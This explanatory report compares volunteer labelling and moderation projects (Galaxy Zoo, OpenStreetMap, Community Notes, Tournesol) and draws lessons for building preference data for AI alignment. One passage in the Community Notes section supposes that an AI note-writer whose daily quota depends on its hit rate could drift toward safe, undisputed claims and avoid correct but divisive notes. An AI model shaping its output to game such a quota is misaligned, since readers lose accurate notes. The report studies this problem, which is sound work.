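The overall quality was about the same. Volunteers missed more smoke and raised fewer false alarms, even though some of them hoped the videos would force regulators to act and so had a reason to over-report smoke. The researchers caution that the comparison may be unfair because they combined the two groups' votes differently. The workshop probably also helped the volunteers.

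Heavy skew did not prevent good labels here, because a clip either contains smoke or doesn't, and the gold questions tested that judgment. If the same seven people had chosen between chatbot answers, passing an attention test would have shown that they read the answers, but not whether anyone else shared their preferences.

### Sharing the work with an AI classifier

New telescopes photograph far more galaxies than volunteers can look at, so Galaxy Zoo now uses both volunteers and Zoobot, an image classifier trained on earlier votes. For each galaxy, Zoobot predicts the fraction of volunteers who would choose each answer and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction.

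In the Cosmic Dawn round, at least 40 volunteers judged each of the first 16,671 galaxies. For the next 30,676, the team had Zoobot remove a galaxy from the queue once it predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than 20% of volunteers would see a disc or other features. The team retrained Zoobot every week on the new votes. It removed 77.8% of the galaxies early, including 528 that nobody had seen, and the average number of votes per galaxy fell to 14.

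This skips plain round galaxies efficiently. A project that applied the same rule to preferences would stop asking about a pair of answers when up to a fifth of people prefer the less popular one. People with the minority taste would have fewer chances to record it, and the next version of the classifier would learn from votes that under-represent them.

Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, went further with images from the Euclid space telescope, which will eventually show the detailed shapes of about 100 million galaxies. Their 9,976 volunteers labelled 114,000 galaxies, most of which got only five votes. At five votes each, the team could cover 110,000 galaxies with the votes that 13,750 would need at 40 each. The team expected a wider range of galaxies to help Zoobot more than precise labels would, provided the training took the uncertainty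 into account, but it did not compare the two approaches.

To check the predictions, the team had 25 volunteers judge each of about 3,500 randomly chosen galaxies. Zoobot's predicted vote fractions were typically within 10 percentage points of the volunteers'. The error was about 4 points for whether a galaxy is a disc seen from the side and 17 points for whether it has two spiral arms. Because the test used volunteers' votes as the standard, it can't detect a bias that Zoobot learned from volunteers.

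A preference project could copy the design by collecting one or two votes on most pairs and 25 votes on each pair in a small random sample. The sample would show how often people disagree, and whether the reward model predicts the size of the split or only the winner.

*Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025), which reports early results from more than 2,500 volunteers, found that people and AI together identified complex shapes better than automated methods alone. People were especially good at recognising rare or ambiguous objects.

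Claims about how this division of labour affects motivation are mostly guesses. The Cosmic Dawn team expected volunteers to enjoy the work more with fewer plain galaxies, and Walmsley and colleagues avoided showing too many "blobs" for the same reason. But *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026) warns that both automation and its environmental impact may put volunteers off, and that tools that raise productivity and retention may leave people fewer opportunities to learn. It lists these as questions for research.

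Fewer people took part in Cosmic Dawn after Galaxy Zoo added Zoobot, but volunteer projects usually lose people after launch, so Zoobot may not have caused the drop. Galaxy Zoo could test this by giving a random half of its newcomers the filtered queue and the other half ordinary galaxies, then counting how many in each group come back.

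## OpenStreetMap: checking changes after they go live

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that anyone with an account can edit. As on English Wikipedia, changes go live immediately and other volunteers check them afterwards. Many companies copy the data into their own maps, so a mistake can remain in those copies after someone has corrected the original.

### Changesets and reverts

The map is made up of elements, which are points, lines and groups of these, with labels such as street names. The software bundles a person's edits into a changeset, which can hold up to 10,000 elements and closes after an hour without activity (OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Changeset*). Mappers are supposed to describe what they changed and can name a source, such as an aerial photograph. Others can look up the changesets in their area and comment on them publicly.

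OpenStreetMap keeps the earlier versions of every object. If version 5 of a street replaces the right name with an insult, a mapper can upload a changeset that restores the name from version 4, which creates version 6. Tools can revert a whole changeset at once. In *Reduce maximum changeset size to 10k changes*, Norman (2016) expected smaller changesets to make big reverts easier, because mappers could download smaller changesets reliably.

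Reverting in bulk can also destroy good work. If somebody has since corrected the street's speed limit, restoring version 4 removes that correction too. In *My changesets reverted without even an attempt to contact me* (November 2026), Liotier complains that an experienced mapper reverted three of his large changesets and left misshapen objects behind. He says he could easily have fixed the errors if anyone had told him. This is only his side of the dispute, but an unexplained revert of three large batches could plausibly discourage even a committed volunteer.

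### The Data Working Group

OpenStreetMap expects local mappers to deal with vandalism first. When they can't, they can turn to the Data Working Group, a team of volunteers with extra powers. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Data Working Group*, members can hide offensive comments, remove illegally copied data from the public history, and block accounts for up to ten years.

Most of their blocks only require the mapper to read a message before saving another edit, which is a good way to reach people who ignore comments. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Ban Policy* normally requires a warning in the person's own language and consensus within the group before a long-term block. Members can skip these steps when blocking accounts that exist only for vandalism.

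Many edits reported as vandalism turn out to be misunderstandings. Some newcomers think they are editing a private copy and delete everything they don't want on "their" map. A message can solve this problem, while a ban would lose a potential contributor.

Very few people do this work. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG activity report for Q3, 2023* reports 1,151 new cases in three months and a median first response time of six hours. Thirteen members were active, and the busiest five handled 93% of cases. Croatian Wikipedia's administrators abused a similar concentration of power. As safeguards, OpenStreetMap publishes every block, and people can ask for a different member to review their case or complain to the foundation's board.

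### Three weeks from New York to Snapchat

On 10 August 2018 an OpenStreetMap user gave New York City an antisemitic name, one of more than 80 abusive label changes. Edit records show that another mapper reverted them in under two hours (Nakashima, 2018, *Why you can't always trust your handy map app*). But on 30 August the name appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare and other apps that used maps from the company Mapbox.

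Mapbox had a system for preventing this. A month earlier, *Validation talk at SOTM Milan* (manoharuss, 2018) had advertised a talk about the company's "bulletproof protection" against vandalism. According to a post by Mapbox's chief executive on the day of the incident (Gundersen, *Zero tolerance for hate speech*), software quarantined the edit, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake. The software had not treated the word "Jew" in the new name as a risk, because many legitimate labels contain it.

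Accounts differ on what happened during the 20 days. According to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018), the software flagged the edit on 16 August, and the mistaken approval then took two weeks to reach the public map. Nakashima describes a backlog that reviewers took 20 days to clear. The name then stayed up for about four hours, and Mapbox fixed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it.

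In both versions, OpenStreetMap had been showing the correct name for almost three weeks when Mapbox published the wrong one. Comparing each approved change with the current map just before publication would have prevented the incident. Treating one person's edits as a batch would also have prevented it, since Mapbox had blocked all the user's other changes.

Mapbox instead planned to have more than one person review each change. This should help, but its reviewers checked about 70,000 changes a day and blocked around 50 cases of vandalism, or one in 1,400. People who see almost nothing but harmless changes may start approving changes out of habit, and a second reviewer could do the same.

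### Waiting before using the data

Some organisations now deliberately use slightly old data. Overture Maps, which combines OpenStreetMap with other sources, releases data monthly. Its *2026-06-17 release notes* (2026) give 2 June as the cut-off date for OpenStreetMap's transport data, 15 days before publication. According to a reply in *Plans for more frequent data releases*, most of the delay comes from cleaning and validation.

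Others screen the changes as they arrive. Facebook breaks up to 5 million changes a day into small related groups, which people or software review before accepting them into its own version of the map (Facebook's *MaRS*). Smaller organisations can use Clearance, a free program that passes on ordinary changes and holds suspicious ones for review. It can also simply hold recent changes for a while. Rodrigo (2026), in *Clearance*, counts more than 40 users, including emergency services in the Spanish region of Navarre.

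A one-day wait would have kept the 2018 slur out of the apps, provided the software then fetched the latest version. But waiting also delays good edits, such as one marking a newly closed bridge that an ambulance driver needs to know about. It also depends on other people checking the live map in the meantime, because an error nobody notices will still be there after 15 days.

### Deleting power plants in South Korea

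According to a mapper in the forum discussion *Removing names from Military landuse areas*, a South Korean news report in October 2025 misrepresented OpenStreetMap as a security threat. New accounts then began removing military bases and power plants from the map, and the deletions surged in late November. On 3 December, KennyDap wrote in *KennyDap's Diary* that he had rolled back hundreds of changes in a week and that moderators had helped him ban more than 50 accounts.

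KennyDap, a Russian living in Seoul, found the bad edits on a public list of suspicious changes and reverted them with a one-click tool. In *How is your community responding to the removal of security facilities*, he guesses that the vandals spent hundreds of times more effort than he did. In the same discussion, a Korean mapper says that being a Korean national made it difficult to tackle the problem personally. Outsiders could help because anyone can see a power plant in an aerial photograph, whereas Scots Wikipedia needed people who could read Scots.

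Some of these editors probably thought they were protecting their country, so they may not have acted in bad faith. OpenStreetMap doesn't have to judge their motives, because deleting a real power plant breaks its rules whatever the reason. In *pohang1123 blocked by Taya_S*, a member of the Data Working Group blocks one account for ten years and explains that anything that exists can be mapped, whatever a government or company wants.

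### Detecting vandalism automatically

Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, built a detector called OVID that scores whole changesets. It uses three kinds of information:

- the changeset itself, including its size, the area it covers and the length of its comment
- the editor's history, including the age of the account and the number of past edits
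- the individual edits, including whether someone deleted an object or changed its name

OVID learns which edits in a changeset to weight most heavily, so one abusive name can stand out among ordinary changes. For large changesets, though, it ignores the individual edits and relies on its other inputs.

The researchers collected about 9,000 changesets that mappers had reverted as vandalism between 2014 and 2019, and added an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary ones. They trained OVID on 70% of these and tested it on 20%, making sure no editor appeared in both groups. They also tested it on about 1,000 cases of vandalism that mappers had listed by hand, again mixed with as many ordinary changesets, so random guessing would be right half the time.

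| Detector | Accuracy on reverted vandalism | Accuracy on the hand-made list |
|---|---|---|
| OVID | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| OVID without the editor's history | 72.3% | 54.5% |
| OVID with only the editor's history | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| GloVe+CNN (describes the edits in words) | 78.2% | 57.7% |
| OSMWatchman (designed for buildings) | 75.2% | 54.3% |
| WDVD (designed for the database Wikidata) | 75.1% | 65.6% |
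| OSMPatrol (fixed rules) | 57.1% | 53.9% |

On both tests, OVID did better with only data about who made the changes than with all its other data. Without the editor's history, it was barely better than guessing on the hand-made list.

These accuracies make OVID look more useful than it would be in practice, because half of the test changesets were vandalism. In a 2018 State of the Map talk, *Can we validate every change on OSM*, Mapbox put the true share at 0.2% of edits. OVID caught 83% of the vandalism in the first test but also flagged about 20% of the ordinary changesets. If 0.2% of changesets are vandalism, OVID would correctly flag about 166 out of every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 20,300.

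Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest a stricter setting for blocking changesets automatically. In the test, 97% of the changesets flagged at this setting were vandalism, but it caught only 20% of all the vandalism. Out of the same 100,000 changesets, it would block about 40 bad ones and about 620 good ones. OVID would be better suited to choosing which changesets people check first.

### When being new counts as suspicious

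OVID considers a mapper's history, which honest newcomers don't have yet. It also considers their editing software, on the theory that vandals prefer basic programs, but beginners prefer them too. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the false alarms involve newcomers, so a project using such a detector should measure this separately.

OpenStreetMap now also limits how fast new accounts can edit. It introduced the limit after new accounts running scripts deleted most of the data for Tel Aviv in October 2023. *What happens when VGI is threatened* (Grinberger and Minghini, 2024) describes how more accounts kept replacing those that the Data Working Group banned. The scripts also distorted objects as far away as Crete, because they altered coastlines that extended beyond Israel.

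On their first day, mappers can make up to 1,000 edits an hour. A square building takes five edits, four for the corners and one for the outline, so this allows about 200 buildings an hour. The limit rises to 100,000 edits an hour over the first week.

HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* estimates that the limit, had it existed between January and October 2023, would have stopped 3,304 of 132,423 new mappers (2.5%) at some point. The Data Working Group had blocked only 294 of them for vandalism. Most of the rest were probably honest, and 58% of the 3,304 were taking part in humanitarian mapping, often at events where beginners get a short training session and then draw buildings for an hour or more. A beginner whom the limit stops halfway through may have no other session planned.

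Counting changesets makes the limit look better. Of the changesets that would have hit the limit, 69% came from 134 accounts that had since been deleted and 16% came from humanitarian mappers. HeiGIT could not tell how many of the deleted accounts were vandals. Doubling the limit to 2,000 edits would have cut the number of humanitarian mappers affected from 1,904 to 312 and still caught a high proportion of the changesets from deleted accounts, so HeiGIT recommends 2,000 or 2,500. It could not measure whether people who hit the limit come back, because its data predates the limit.

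### Paid teams and organised groups

Companies and charities also edit OpenStreetMap in teams. Mapbox reported fixing more than 200 defects a day in 2018, and a team at Facebook later fixed over 360 cases of vandalism. But a team that misunderstands the rules can make the same mistake across a whole country, and other mappers need to know whom to contact.

OpenStreetMap's guidelines require organised groups to identify themselves. In one block notice, the Data Working Group tells a mapper to have a profile page that names their employer and describes their work. It also asks the mapper to show the guidelines to their superiors, who can change how the team works. In another notice, a group is asked to explain its abbreviations and to repair existing objects instead of deleting and redrawing them.

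Disclosure also makes it easier to measure contributor skew. In February 2026, Snijder wrote to six accounts that seemed to be working together (*rekakovacs blocked by Taya_S*). Most of their edits had the comment "update" and named no source. The effective number of contributors would be six if the accounts had contributed equally, but closer to one if they were all following one manager's instructions.

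For the same reason, a map can still be inaccurate in an area with many mappers. Suppose each person who edits near a wrongly named street has a 10% chance of noticing and correcting the error. The error has a 59% chance of remaining after five such people have edited and a 12% chance after 20. As in Galaxy Zoo, extra people don't help when they all make the same mistake, for example by tracing buildings from the same misaligned photograph.

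Counting accounts can even give the wrong direction of change, since the South Korean wave added more than 50 accounts but made the map worse. A fair test would compare the map with an official survey in areas of a similar type, because cities may have both more mappers and better photographs.

### Applying this to alignment data

An alignment project could group each person's labels into batches with a date and an anonymous code. If it found that someone had used a script or misread the instructions, it could withdraw all the affected batches at once. Aya's author codes already allow this, but OpenAssistant's rankings have no such codes. An anonymous site such as compar:IA could at least batch votes by session.

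If the project kept withdrawn labels in a version history, it could restore any that were withdrawn by mistake. Developers could record which version they trained on and check for withdrawals immediately before training, a step that Mapbox missed.

Raters who work for a company whose chatbot they are judging should have to say so. The project could tag their votes, just as compar:IA could tag those from school courses. Groups that want to rig a ranking won't identify themselves, and they are harder to find than careless mapping teams because many identical votes can also come from people who share a taste.

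Delaying a release of preference labels would accomplish little unless the project used the time to run its own checks. A wrong street name on a map may annoy a resident, who can fix it during the delay, but preference labels have no such readers.

An alignment data project also couldn't settle most disputes as OpenStreetMap does, by checking what is really there. Someone can visit a road and read the sign, but no one can check in the same way whether a volunteer really preferred the shorter answer. Even in OpenStreetMap, the Data Working Group finds disputes over borders and languages difficult because each side is correct by its own definition, and nearly all disagreements about preferences are like this.

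## Community Notes and Tournesol: rules that limit what one group can decide

People usually settle a dispute by majority vote when both sides are right by their own standards. Two volunteer projects count votes differently. Community Notes, on the social network X, publishes a comment only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Tournesol, a Swiss site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, limits how far any one person can move a score.

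### How a note gets onto X

Community Notes started in January 2021 as Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (2022) is the founding paper on its rule for limiting what one group can decide. Contributors write notes, usually a sentence or two with links, to add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar systems.

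X decides which notes to show with a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people with different perspectives. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and X, give its core formula:

r = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here r is the predicted rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and μ is the overall mean. i(rater) is higher for people who rate generously, and i(note) is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it is positive when they match and negative when they clash.

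The software chooses all these numbers together so that the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty that keeps the numbers small. People who tend to rate the same notes the same way end up with similar viewpoint numbers, without having to declare their politics. Selvam and colleagues say the resulting scale typically corresponds to political orientation.

X normally shows a note only if its note term is above 0.40. Suppose the mean and the rater term add up to 0.2 for every rater, and each rater's viewpoint is either +0.5 or −0.5.

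| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +0.5 | 90, all of whom find it helpful | 6, of whom 5 find it helpful |
| Raters at −0.5 | 10, none of whom find it helpful | 6, of whom 5 find it helpful |
| Share who find it helpful | 90% | 83% |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

With the raters' numbers fixed, the software in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, with viewpoint along the bottom. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the note term is the height of the line at viewpoint zero, minus the 0.2. For Note A, the line climbs from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, so its height in the middle is 0.5 and the note term is 0.3. Another 900 supporters at +0.5 would not change this. Note B's line is flat at 0.83, which gives 0.63. (The penalty, left out here, would lower Note B's score somewhat because it has few ratings.)

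A plain majority vote would have favoured Note A, as would OpenAssistant's ranked pairs method.

The same geometry means that a negative rating can raise a note's score. Suppose all the raters so far are at −0.5 and like the note. If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the line gets steeper and its value at zero rises, which raises the score. Selvam and colleagues consider this arguably undesirable.

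### Accurate notes that nobody sees

There is fairly strong evidence that the notes that appear are accurate and reduce the spread of posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on Community Notes, summarises the main studies. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts dropped by 46% once a post had a note. Chuai and colleagues found that spread fell by 62% on average and that the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled.

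But a note can only affect what happens after it appears. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite an average delay of 26 hours. If 80% of a post's reposts came before its note, a 46% cut in the later reposts would reduce the total by only about 9%. Truong and colleagues also say there is only weak consensus that notes reduce engagement, particularly early in a post's spread.

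Most notes never appear to users. Of the 1.85 million notes contributors had written by January 2025, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which accurate notes were never shown to users on 74% of the misleading posts that had them.

A correct note on a divisive subject may never win support from both sides, so critics of bridging can cite numbers like these. But notes also fail because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for being shown. The other 46% could include many correct but divisive notes, though the published figures don't show how many.

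Truong and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a shortage of ratings is a large part of the problem. They simulated notes and raters with known qualities and ran X's published algorithm on them. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm hid 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it hid more than 40% under all the conditions they tried. The results depend on their assumptions about how people rate, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to X.

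Raters may also be harsh on notes about complicated claims. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that when a claim was harder to fact-check, raters were more likely to fault the note for missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect, biased or badly sourced. The effect is small, but it means a true note can fail because raters find it incomplete, even if nobody objects to it politically.

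The low success rate probably also drives writers away. The share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, and people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. Lowering the 0.40 threshold would publish more notes, but would also make it easier for one camp or a group of fake accounts to get a bad note published. X has instead tried to get more notes written and to direct raters to promising ones.

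### Heavy raters and coordinated raters

The rule limits what one viewpoint can decide, but doesn't by itself stop a few people from supplying most of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that about 20% of the raters supplied 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth were also the most politically polarised.

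Nudo and colleagues then deleted the ten most active raters' ratings and ran the algorithm again. Of 152,565 notes that had been shown, 4,587 (3%) lost that status, which is a lot for ten people. Deleting the same number of ratings at random would also have pushed some notes below the threshold, so the result doesn't prove that the ten raters' opinions were unusual. On the live site, other people might have rated those notes instead.

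Deliberate sabotage is harder to handle. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, some raters marked down any note they thought was good enough to publish. The algorithm has a filter that removes people whose ratings often disagree with the final decisions, and it worked well while saboteurs were rare. Once about 12% of raters were consistently sabotaging notes, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer removed them, and every helpful note stayed hidden. Smaller groups that coordinated against notes of one viewpoint could suppress those notes too.

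Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which a group tries to get a bad note published. Bridging makes this harder than ordinary vote rigging, because support from one side isn't enough. But the software infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a group can build rating histories that make its accounts look like they belong to people who disagree. In simulations on real data, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. This didn't work for any note that already scored low enough to count as "not helpful".

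These results cover the core formula without X's other safeguards, several of which address the attack:

- Software looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways.
- X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must gather more ratings.
- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
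- X computes a second score using only ratings that it asked contributors to give. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden.

X added the last safeguard because of this research. It looks the most promising because attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. Chatbot Arena makes vote rigging harder in a similar way by pairing models at random.

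In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose changing the formula. They object that it gives careful and careless raters the same influence on the note term once it has accounted for viewpoint. Their version multiplies the note term by a number for each rater, which is high if that person's ratings track the estimated quality of notes and close to zero if they don't. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the original's accuracy on high-traffic notes. It also resisted simulated coordinated attacks better.

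No list of truly good notes exists to test against, so the evaluation on real ratings depends on how consistent those ratings are with each other. The weights also resemble Galaxy Zoo's, which favoured people who agreed with everyone else. Removing the effect of political viewpoint first makes the weights fairer, but a rater whose taste differs in a way the scale doesn't capture would still look unreliable.

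### AI writers and models trained on the ratings

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, while people still do all the rating. A new program must submit 50 notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and relevance to the post. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers would average about 1.4% by this measure.

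X's own program, Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public in June 2026. Even if the rest of the shown notes came from thousands of equally active people, the effective number of writers would be below four. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between the start of the scheme and September 2026.

The Community Writer's notes receive 22% of ratings but make up more than half of the notes shown. The Writer picks posts that are likely to get a helpful note, rejects its own weaker drafts, and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note seems unlikely to be rated helpful. Deleting notes early saves raters effort, but it gives the first few raters more power than they would have over a note that stayed up.

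Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but people might not have written notes on the others anyway. In contrast, 30% had notes only from people, so human writers still cover posts that AI misses.

Li, De and colleagues proposed this division of labour before it began, in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). They also proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback", in which ratings from a diverse group help train a language model to write better notes. This resembles RLHF, except that a note succeeds only if it appeals to people with different viewpoints.

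X now trains models on Community Notes data. One of the two models that write notes for the Community Writer is a version of Grok, X's chatbot model, further trained based on which notes people found helpful. Another customised version predicts whether a draft will succeed. The published success rates cover the whole system, including its choice of posts and its filters, so they don't show how much the training helped.

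Both the training and the daily limits could make the suppression of divisive notes worse. If a program kept writing correct notes on heavily disputed subjects, few of them would be accepted and its daily limit would fall. Its safest option is to write about claims that both sides will readily accept as false. People don't face this quota, which is a good reason to keep human writers involved.

### Tournesol limits each person's pull

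In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) set out to build a trustworthy public database of human judgments for training recommendation algorithms. A volunteer picks two videos and moves a slider to show which one the site should recommend more widely, and by how much. Volunteers can also answer nine optional questions about qualities such as reliability and clarity, and say how confident they are.

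The software first turns each person's comparisons into personal scores, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model. It then combines the personal scores into one public score per video. An average would be the obvious choice, but anyone could move it as far as they liked by giving an extreme score. Tournesol instead chooses the public score ρ that minimises

Σ w × |θ − ρ| + ν × ρ²

where θ is one person's score for the video, w is that person's weight and the sum runs over everyone who rated it. The first part adds up the distances between the public score and the personal scores. Because it uses plain distance, each person pulls the public score towards their own with the same force however far away they are, a principle that Hoang and colleagues call "one voter, one unit force". The second part pulls the score towards zero, with a strength ν that was set to 1 in 2021.

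Suppose four people with full weight give a video scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth person then joins them.

| Fifth person's score | Mean | Median | Tournesol's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 22 | 3 | 1.5 |
| −100 | −18 | 2 | 1 |

Exaggerating from 5 to 100 moves the mean by 19 points but doesn't change the other two results. Tournesol's result in the first row is 1.5. When the public score ρ is between 1 and 2, four people pull it up and one pulls it down, for a net upward force of 3. The pull towards zero is 2ρ, which balances that force when ρ is 1.5. With many raters, the pull towards zero has little effect and the result approaches the median.

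That pull matters for videos with few ratings. If only one person has rated a video, its public score can't go above 0.5, so one enthusiast can't send an obscure video to the top. Weights similarly limit how much influence a person gains by comparing the same video repeatedly. A person who has compared a video R times gets a weight of R/(R + 3), which is 0.5 after three comparisons, is 0.75 after nine, and never reaches 1.

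Contributions to Tournesol were already very uneven in 2021. This rule keeps the most active contributors from dominating videos that many others have rated, but it limits them less on videos with few raters. Someone who rates 1,000 such videos still has a large influence on all of them, within the cap for each video.

The rule also does not protect against a majority. If 60 people score a video at +2 and 40 score it at −2, the mean is 0.4, but Tournesol's rule gives 2, as if the 40 had not voted. Community Notes would withhold approval because the two groups disagree. A bounded rule therefore protects well against one extreme or dishonest person, but bridging protects better against one large group.

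People use rating scales differently, so one person's 2 may mean the same as another's 10, and most people rate only a few videos. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) introduces Mehestan, a method for combining such scores while limiting each voter's effect, and Tournesol has adapted it.

The other problem is how to score videos that nobody has compared. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that generalise to new items, including the methods used for chatbots, can lower an item's score after someone prefers it. Suppose a model scores videos only by length, and a person prefers a one-minute video to a two-minute one. The model learns to give fewer points per minute, so both scores fall, including the preferred video's. Fageot and colleagues prove that a class of models avoids this,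 but they tested its accuracy only on synthetic data.

### Who gets a vote

A cap on each person's influence doesn't work if one person can open 100 accounts, so Tournesol counts only verified accounts in its public scores. In 2021, verification required an email address from an organisation unlikely to hand out many fake ones, such as a university or the World Health Organization, so Gmail addresses didn't qualify.

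Hoang and colleagues admitted that relying on trusted email domains excluded most potential contributors and still couldn't guarantee that every account was genuine. They proposed vouching, in which a member confirms that another account belongs to a real person with no other account. Verified members have limited vouching power, and a newcomer must receive enough of it to gain a vote. Tournesol's later design assigns voting rights using both trusted email domains and the trust that spreads through these vouchers.

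Vouching lets in people who don't qualify through their employer, but they still need to know a member. A site that grows this way will probably attract people similar to its existing members. Hoang and colleagues expected young, male, technically minded volunteers to be over-represented, and were considering giving more voting weight to underrepresented groups.

X chose a lighter check, requiring contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Selvam and colleagues found that maintaining accounts is by far the largest cost of an attack, so stricter checks would make attacks more expensive. They still prefer to ask randomly chosen contributors for ratings, because stricter checks would also shut out honest people. Random selection works best on a large site, since a sample drawn from a few dozen volunteers would contain hardly anyone.

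Giving everyone an equal vote also discards expertise. Tournesol's 2021 rule gave an immunologist and a layperson the same maximum influence over the score of a video about vaccines. Hoang and colleagues agreed that experts should probably have more say on technical subjects, particularly where misconceptions are common, and listed this as a research problem. The case for giving experts more say is strong for factual questions but much weaker for preferences, since an immunologist has no special knowledge of whether other people like short answers. Even for factual questions, somebody has to decide who counts as an expert, and a small group could abuse that power as Croatian Wikipedia's administrators abused theirs.

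### No test on chatbot preferences yet

Nobody seems to have tested either rule on chatbot preference data. Hoang and colleagues hoped in 2021 that their database would eventually help build ethical language models, but called this a very open challenge. For bridging, the closest example is X's training of Grok, but it involves notes on misleading posts, where accuracy matters more than taste.

The closest experiment on training methods, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), compared other rules for combining rewards from different groups of people, such as taking the average, the lowest or the highest. On a ranking task, the best-performing rule had an average alignment score of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for a model trained on the population's averaged preferences. This is some evidence that the choice of rule matters, but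 the experiment didn't test whether bridging or a bounded rule would do as well.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the standard method fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons. Suppose notes A and B from the earlier example were chatbot answers, and 90% of people preferred A to a third answer while 83% preferred B to it. The reward model would put A 2.2 points above the third answer and B 1.6 points above it, so training would favour A, the divisive answer, whereas bridging would favour B.

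Whether that is better depends on the question. For a factual answer about a political dispute, support from both sides is a useful sign of fairness. For a question about grief, bridging might select a vague reply that neither religious nor secular people mind, even though a chatbot could give each user the kind of reply they want. A test should therefore measure people's satisfaction with the resulting answers as well as agreement between groups.

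Such a test also needs data that most open projects don't have. Both rules require a code that identifies each voter, which OpenAssistant's released rankings and compar:IA's votes lack. Bridging also needs people with different views to judge the same answers, which rarely happens on an arena. A project could collect this data by showing the same few hundred pairs of answers to many registered volunteers. It could then train otherwise identical models, one with pooled votes, one with a bridging rule and one with a bounded rule.

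## Experiments on data dominated by a few contributors

Community Notes and Tournesol limit what a few people can decide, and both sometimes ignore honest opinions to do it. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage a few dominant contributors can do. Simple statistics can be used to estimate this fairly well for averages, but the evidence for trained models is patchier, and most of it comes from paid workers and simulations.

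### Why more labels from the same people help little

Suppose a project wants to know how strongly people in general prefer detailed answers to short ones. Each label reflects one person's taste plus some noise, such as a hurried click. If s stands for each contributor's share of the labels and N for the total number of labels, then

variance of the average = (variance between people) × (sum of s²) + (noise variance) / N

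When the variance is lower, the average is likely to be closer to the true average. Collecting more labels reduces only the part of the variance that comes from noise. The other part depends on the sum of the contributors' squared shares of the data, which equals one divided by the effective number of contributors.

In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 people supply 5% of the data each. Suppose the whole group gives 100,000 labels, the variance between people is 0.1, and the noise variance is 1, so noise affects a single label far more than differences between people do. Those differences still contribute 0.1 × 0.02525 = 0.002525 to the total variance, about 250 times the 1/100,000 = 0.00001 that noise contributes. Doubling the number of labels with the same shares would cut the total variance by only 0.2%, whereas spreading the original 100,000 labels evenly over the 1,000 people would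 make it 23 times smaller.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves the familiar rule that doubling the number of judgments halves the variance. The proof requires each judgment to come from an independently drawn person, so it doesn't apply when one person contributes thousands of labels.

If the project caps each person at 1,000 labels (1% of the original total), each of the ten core contributors loses 4,000 labels, and the project discards 40% of its data. The effective number of contributors rises from about 40 to about 287, and the variance falls to about a seventh of its earlier value.

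The cap helps because people's tastes differ. In a factual task where the variance between people was only 0.0001, noise would dominate, and the same cap would increase the estimate's variance by about 36%. Heavy skew did little harm in Project RISE, where volunteers looked for smoke. Capping its seven core contributors would have discarded the best labels.

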